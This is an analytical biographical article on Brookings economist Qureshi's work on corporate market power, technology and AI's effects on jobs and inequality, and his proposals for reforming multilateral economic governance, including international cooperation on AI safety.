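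The IMF had made the objection more forcefully two months earlier. *The Rise of Corporate Market Power and Its Macroeconomic Effects* (2019), a chapter in its *World Economic Outlook*, used data on nearly 1 million companies in 27 economies. It concluded that market power had risen mainly because more productive and innovative firms were winning most of the market, and less because competition policy had weakened. It also found that markups in advanced economies had risen by only about 8 percent since 2000 and that the economic harm so far was modest.

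The 8 percent rise is closer than it appears to the near-tripling that Qureshi cited for the United States, because the two figures measure different things. The IMF compared the whole price with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The near-tripling, from a study by Jan De Loecker and two colleagues, refers only to the part of the price above marginal cost, which rose from 21 percent of that cost to 61 percent. Measured the IMF's way, that is an increase of about a third, still larger than 8 percent. The study also covers 36 years, compared with fewer than 20 for the IMF, and includes only US listed companies.

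Qureshi discussed the IMF's chapter at a conference and then responded to it in a May 2019 Brookings commentary, *The rise of corporate market power*. He pointed out that the IMF had found a larger increase in the United States than in Europe. Because firms on both continents use much the same technology, he suggested that Europe's stricter enforcement of competition law partly explained the difference. He also thought the IMF had understated the effect on workers, because it left out the growing pay gaps between firms and the shift of business towards companies that pay out less of their income in wages. Finally, he asked why productivity growth was so slow if technology was booming, competition was healthy and the best firms were growing.

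That last question is fair, but it is not proof that competition had weakened, because Gordon's explanation, that the new technology is less useful than it seems, would also answer it. The comparison with Europe is stronger evidence about markups than about productivity. Derviş and Qureshi had noted in 2016 that the slowdown began earlier in most large European economies than in the United States. If stricter competition policy protects productivity growth, Europe should have done better, unless its other problems outweighed the benefit.

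Qureshi finally replied that governments should act in either case, because a company that wins fairly can later use its position to shut others out, for example by buying young rivals. The IMF also recommended keeping competition strong, so he and the IMF were closer on policy than on causes. In the 2021 paper he accepted much of the objection, attributing concentration first to the technology itself and writing that failures of competition policy had "reinforced" it.

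### The edited books and artificial intelligence

Qureshi developed the same themes in three books he co-edited. The first two came from a joint project with the Korea Development Institute. *Growth in a Time of Change* (2020), with Hyeon-Wook Kim, is about economic growth in general. In its opening chapter, *Technology, Change, and a New Growth Agenda*, he noted that the world economy had seemed to recover in 2017 but had slowed again by late 2018. *Shifting Paradigms* (2022), with Woo, looks at how digital technology is changing finance and jobs as well as growth and inequality.

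The third book, *Harnessing Technology for Inclusive Prosperity* (Coulibaly and Qureshi, 2024), has a wider range, with chapters on Latin America, India and Africa as well as on rich countries. It also deals more directly with artificial intelligence (AI). David Autor, an MIT economist who studies technology and jobs, contributed a chapter whose subtitle ends with the words "Vast Uncertainty".

In *Turning technology into a catalyst for shared prosperity*, a Brookings commentary of July 2024, Qureshi and his co-editor Brahima Coulibaly wrote that AI, unlike earlier automation, could threaten some highly skilled work. But they expected it to take over particular tasks rather than whole jobs, and thought skilled workers would usually find it easier to retrain. Qureshi had made almost the same point about tasks in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

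They did not expect mass unemployment, since new jobs and tasks would replace many of the old ones. They were more worried about inequality, which they thought could get much worse even as AI made countries richer. They therefore wanted governments to influence which technologies companies develop, not only to help people adjust afterwards. In 2021 Qureshi had mentioned one reason to do so, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's concern that companies automate too much, replacing workers with machines that are hardly more productive.

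Countries such as China grew by making goods with cheap labor, but Coulibaly and Qureshi warned in the commentary that this advantage shrinks for poorer countries as machines take over low-skilled work. They also wrote that technology makes it easier to sell services across borders, which could give developing countries another way to grow. They did not say how many jobs this might provide.

### Early evidence on AI

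As of 2026, Qureshi's point about slow diffusion had held up well. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70 percent of firms used AI, but about 90 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, according to a Brookings background briefing (2026). The briefing also cites OECD research showing that the gap in AI use between leading and lagging firms is growing. But the survey covers a period when AI was much less capable, and the executives expected larger effects over the next three years.

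The evidence on skills is more mixed. When customer support workers got an AI assistant, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most. An experiment with professional writing tasks also found the largest improvements among the weakest performers. If these results hold more widely, AI could narrow pay gaps within an occupation, whereas Qureshi had mostly described technology that widens them. In a trial with experienced software developers, AI slowed them by 19 percent, but they used tools from early 2025, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

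Who uses AI matters too. In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited a survey in which 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. As of July 2026, he saw little sign of job losses across the economy and treated the effect on pay as an open question, but he pointed to some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. Coulibaly and Qureshi had compared workers by skill level, but a young graduate may be well educated and still lack the experience that makes it easier to change jobs.

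## Present role and work on global economic governance

As of July 2026, Qureshi was a senior fellow in the Global Economy and Development program at Brookings. According to his Brookings profile, he was researching what recent changes in the world economy mean for multilateralism, or cooperation among many countries through shared rules and institutions. He had direct experience with some of those institutions, having prepared meetings of the Development Committee and written reports for the G20.

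### New Global Dynamics

This research follows on from *New Global Dynamics* (2024), a book Qureshi edited with Daehee Jeong, an economist at the Korea Development Institute (KDI). KDI counts the book as its third joint report with Brookings. Qureshi and Jeong asked how the world economy is changing as China grows more powerful, digital technology spreads and the climate warms, and how governments and international institutions should respond. The book opens with their overview, followed by four parts of two chapters each.

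| Part | Subject of chapter | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| The future of globalization | Globalization in a volatile, digital economy | Laura Tyson, John Zysman and Brian Judge |
| | Globalization and the "Asian century" | Wonhyuk Lim |
| Industry | Digital markets and economic strategy | Diane Coyle |
| | Industrial policy | Justin Yifu Lin and Célestin Monga |
| Trade | Digital trade policy | Bernard Hoekman |
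| | Global value chains (production split across countries) | Siwook Lee |
| Finance | Digital technology and the international monetary system | Eswar Prasad |
| | The global financial architecture | Joon-Ho Hahm and Woo Jin Choi |

Climate change has no chapter of its own, although the editors treat it as one of the three main forces.

Qureshi and Jeong summarized their argument in a commentary, *Global economy faces a conflux of change* (2024). They thought globalization was changing shape rather than ending. They feared that the rivalry between the United States and China would split trade and investment, disrupting supply chains and making conflict more likely. They also linked the backlash against globalization to rising inequality, the subject of much of Qureshi's earlier work at Brookings. They concluded that a more contested world has an even greater need for agreed rules, and wanted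 countries to recommit to the existing ones and add new ones for the digital economy.

The rivalry that makes rules more valuable also makes them harder to agree on. Qureshi and Jeong acknowledged that cooperation had become more difficult. They wrote that countries would need to "rise above nationalist and geopolitical interests" on climate, but they did not explain what might lead countries to do so.

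### The case for rebuilding

A year later, Qureshi wanted more than new commitments to the old system. Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and the United States was turning away from the institutions it had helped create. Qureshi wrote two articles with Brahima Coulibaly, who heads his program at Brookings. *Rethinking multilateralism for a new era* (2025) appeared in September, the month of the UN General Assembly's 80th anniversary session. The longer *The world is changing, multilateralism must too* (2025) followed in October, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank.

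Coulibaly and Qureshi called for a new "Bretton Woods moment", a reference to the 1944 conference that laid the groundwork for the IMF, the World Bank and the trade agreement that later became the World Trade Organization (WTO). They suggested asking what governments would build if starting from scratch, and which existing institutions they should close.

Coulibaly and Qureshi attributed the system's troubles partly to its age. The trade rules deal mainly with physical goods, while a growing share of trade consists of services delivered online. The World Bank and similar lenders work mostly with one country at a time, but pandemics and climate change cross borders. Many countries also feel that the institutions no longer represent today's world economy. The WTO has made little progress on anticompetitive practices inside countries, which they considered a major cause of trade disputes.

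They also argued that the backlash against globalization arose mainly because national governments had failed to help the people who lost out from it. If so, better international institutions won't win back public support unless countries also improve their safety nets and train workers for new jobs.

The articles contain no data and do not estimate how much each cause matters. This is a gap because the right remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the rules should help if the main problem is that they are outdated, but if it is the rivalry between the United States and China, the two powers could block or ignore the new rules too.

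### A shorter list of tasks

In September, Coulibaly and Qureshi argued that multilateralism "must have a narrower, sharper focus", limited to two kinds of problem that countries can solve only together. The first is the supply of global public goods, such as a stable climate. These benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay for them, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The second is "beggar-thy-neighbor" policies, which help one country at the expense of others. A tariff can do this, and if other countries retaliate with their own tariffs, all of them may end up poorer.

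Their list was climate protection, public health, financial stability, essential rules for trade and finance, and AI safety. In October they repeated the list, this time as a question about what multilateralism should cover. They expected future cooperation to rest more on shared interests than on shared values, and thought international rules should leave countries more room to choose their own policies.

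The list still covers much of what the IMF and the WTO do, but the World Bank might change more. Coulibaly and Qureshi asked whether development banks could switch their focus to global public goods or whether that would take new institutions. For the Bank, the switch would mean less emphasis on the country-by-country work that Qureshi did there for more than a decade. Poor countries could lose out if money for the climate came at the expense of schools and roads. In the 2008 Global Monitoring Report, Qureshi's team wanted climate money to come on top of other aid. In 2025, he and Coulibaly noted that public money was limited and asked how to attract private finance on a large scale.

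They wanted the United States to lead the reform. They argued that it had probably gained more than any other country from the postwar system, through exports, cheap imports, influence over the rules and the dollar's role as the main reserve currency. They conceded that some countries had broken those rules and that Americans had grown tired of the burden of leadership, but saw these as reasons to reform the system and share that burden differently. They hoped the coming US presidency of the G20 could start the reform.

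### International rules for AI

Coulibaly and Qureshi wrote that AI's risks call for international coordination, and that rivalry between the major powers makes this harder to achieve. They did not explain in detail why AI safety belongs on their list, but it fits their test. A dangerous AI system could do harm far beyond the country that built it, and a country that regulates alone may worry about falling behind.

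The proposal is very general. They did not define AI safety, describe particular dangers, or propose a treaty, an agency or any limits on what companies may build. They also did not say how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. In their articles they argued for making AI safety a priority, but left governments to work out the policy.

Qureshi and Jeong had been slightly more concrete in 2024. They warned that people could misuse AI and that some of the technology is "dual-use", with both civilian and military applications. They wanted countries to balance security concerns against the benefits of spreading the technology widely. But they didn't say where that balance should lie, which is hard to decide because wide access can help poorer countries grow but can also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

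### The joint project with KDI

On December 9, 2025, Brookings and KDI held a conference in Washington, *Quo Vadis Multilateralism?* ("Where are you going, multilateralism?"), to present research from a joint project on how cooperation among countries should change. Qureshi probably took part in the project, given his current research and his work on the earlier books with KDI, but his exact role is unconfirmed.

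George Papaconstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, and the economist Jean Pisani-Ferry opened the discussion with an update of their 2024 book on building global cooperation from the bottom up. In *Globalization and Global Governance in Transition* (2025), they called Trump's second term "much more disruptive" than the first and asked whether the world had reached a tipping point. Other speakers covered trade, financial stability and climate change. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings's initiative on AI and emerging technology, spoke about using AI for the global good.

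Some of the data discussed at the conference supported the complaint that the institutions have not kept up with the world economy. Masha (2025), commenting in *The Global South and Multilateralism* on a paper about developing countries' growing weight between 2007 and 2024, noted that China's share of patents had risen from 9 to 37 percent. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation because their quality varies, but the change is very large.

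Brookings announced at the time that it would publish the research as a book in 2026. The launch of a book on global economic governance, again with KDI, is set for December 8, 2026, at an event titled *Reimagining global economic governance*. The book's title may differ from the event's, and it is unconfirmed whether Qureshi is one of the editors.

### Two traps and three levels of action

In August 2026, Brookings published the commentary *Global economic governance* (2026). It shares arguments and some wording with the 2025 articles, including the phrase "epochal geopolitical transition", so Qureshi may well have written it or helped to write it, but his authorship is unconfirmed.

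The commentary is about two dangers that arise when power shifts between countries. The political scientist Graham Allison named the first the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The modern version is a growing risk of conflict between the United States and China.

The second is the "Kindleberger trap", a term that Joseph Nye proposed in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post. The economist Charles Kindleberger had argued that a lack of leadership helped cause the Great Depression. Britain was in decline and could no longer stabilize the world economy, and the United States was unwilling to take over. According to the commentary, the United States is now giving up this role, and China is neither able nor willing to take it on.

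*The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, an article from Bocconi University in Milan, raises the possibility that the two powers could avoid war by settling matters between themselves and still leave the world economy without leadership. But its definition of the Kindleberger trap also suggests that a broad group of countries could provide that leadership in place of a single country.

The commentary proposes action at three levels:

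- **Global.** The IMF and the World Bank should concentrate more on financial stability and the climate, and give underrepresented countries a bigger say. The WTO should allow more flexible forms of cooperation and update its rules on competition, national security and digital trade.
- **Plurilateral.** Groups of willing countries should go ahead without waiting for everyone to agree. Examples include trade agreements and "climate clubs", whose members cooperate on climate policy. The commentary also mentions governing AI as a possible field for such groups, but gives no details.
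- **National.** Countries should make their own economies more resilient to disruptions in trade and finance.

In October 2025, Coulibaly and Qureshi had asked whether plurilateral agreements help the multilateral system or threaten it. The commentary argues that they can help. It calls the approach "pathfinder multilateralism" because a small group can start something that others join later. It also expresses hope that small and middle powers, which have more to gain from rules than the great powers do, can act as a stabilizing "third pole".

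### What can middle powers achieve?

Eswar Prasad, who wrote the chapter on digital technology and money in *New Global Dynamics*, is more pessimistic. He is a professor at Cornell University and, like Qureshi, a senior fellow at Brookings. In a 2026 book, he describes a "doom loop" in which discontent with globalization leads voters to support measures such as tariffs, which make the world economy less stable and add to the discontent.

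In an interview with Nicholas Gordon of *Fortune* (2026), Prasad called the middle powers a "motley group" of rich and poor countries whose interests do not fully align. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged them to form different alliances for different issues, an approach known as "variable geometry". Prasad replied that such alliances lack common values and "fundamental trust", and that a new rules-based order is hard to build without them. His objection also applies to Coulibaly and Qureshi, who expected cooperation to depend more on interests than on values.

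Prasad uses India as an example of how interests can clash. India would like a bigger role in international institutions but worries that redistributing power at the IMF would benefit China even more. Making the IMF more representative could therefore divide the countries that are supposed to support reform.

One answer is that plurilateral agreements do not have to replace the whole global system. Countries that disagree about the IMF can still sign a trade agreement, and if it works well, others may join. This is the idea behind pathfinder multilateralism, which is compatible with Prasad's argument. But it works better for trade, where members gain even if others stay out, than for climate or AI safety, where the largest powers can undo much of what the others achieve.

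In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, Kahler (2026) argued that alternatives to the major powers must play a larger role, whether the aim is to preserve the current order, reform it or replace it. This argument gives middle powers a reason to try but does not show that they will succeed. The economist Danny Quah disagreed with Prasad about the causes of the disorder, giving economic forces at least as much weight as geopolitics. Quah also doubted that middle powers were the answer, because relying on powerful countries to look after everyone else had failed before.

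Prasad's interview also points to a problem with the commentary's advice that countries protect their own economies. Companies that did business in China used to lobby against a break between the two powers, which helped keep relations stable. As they move out to reduce their risks, they have less reason to lobby. Each company or country may be safer with fewer ties to a rival, but if all of them cut back, conflict could become more likely.
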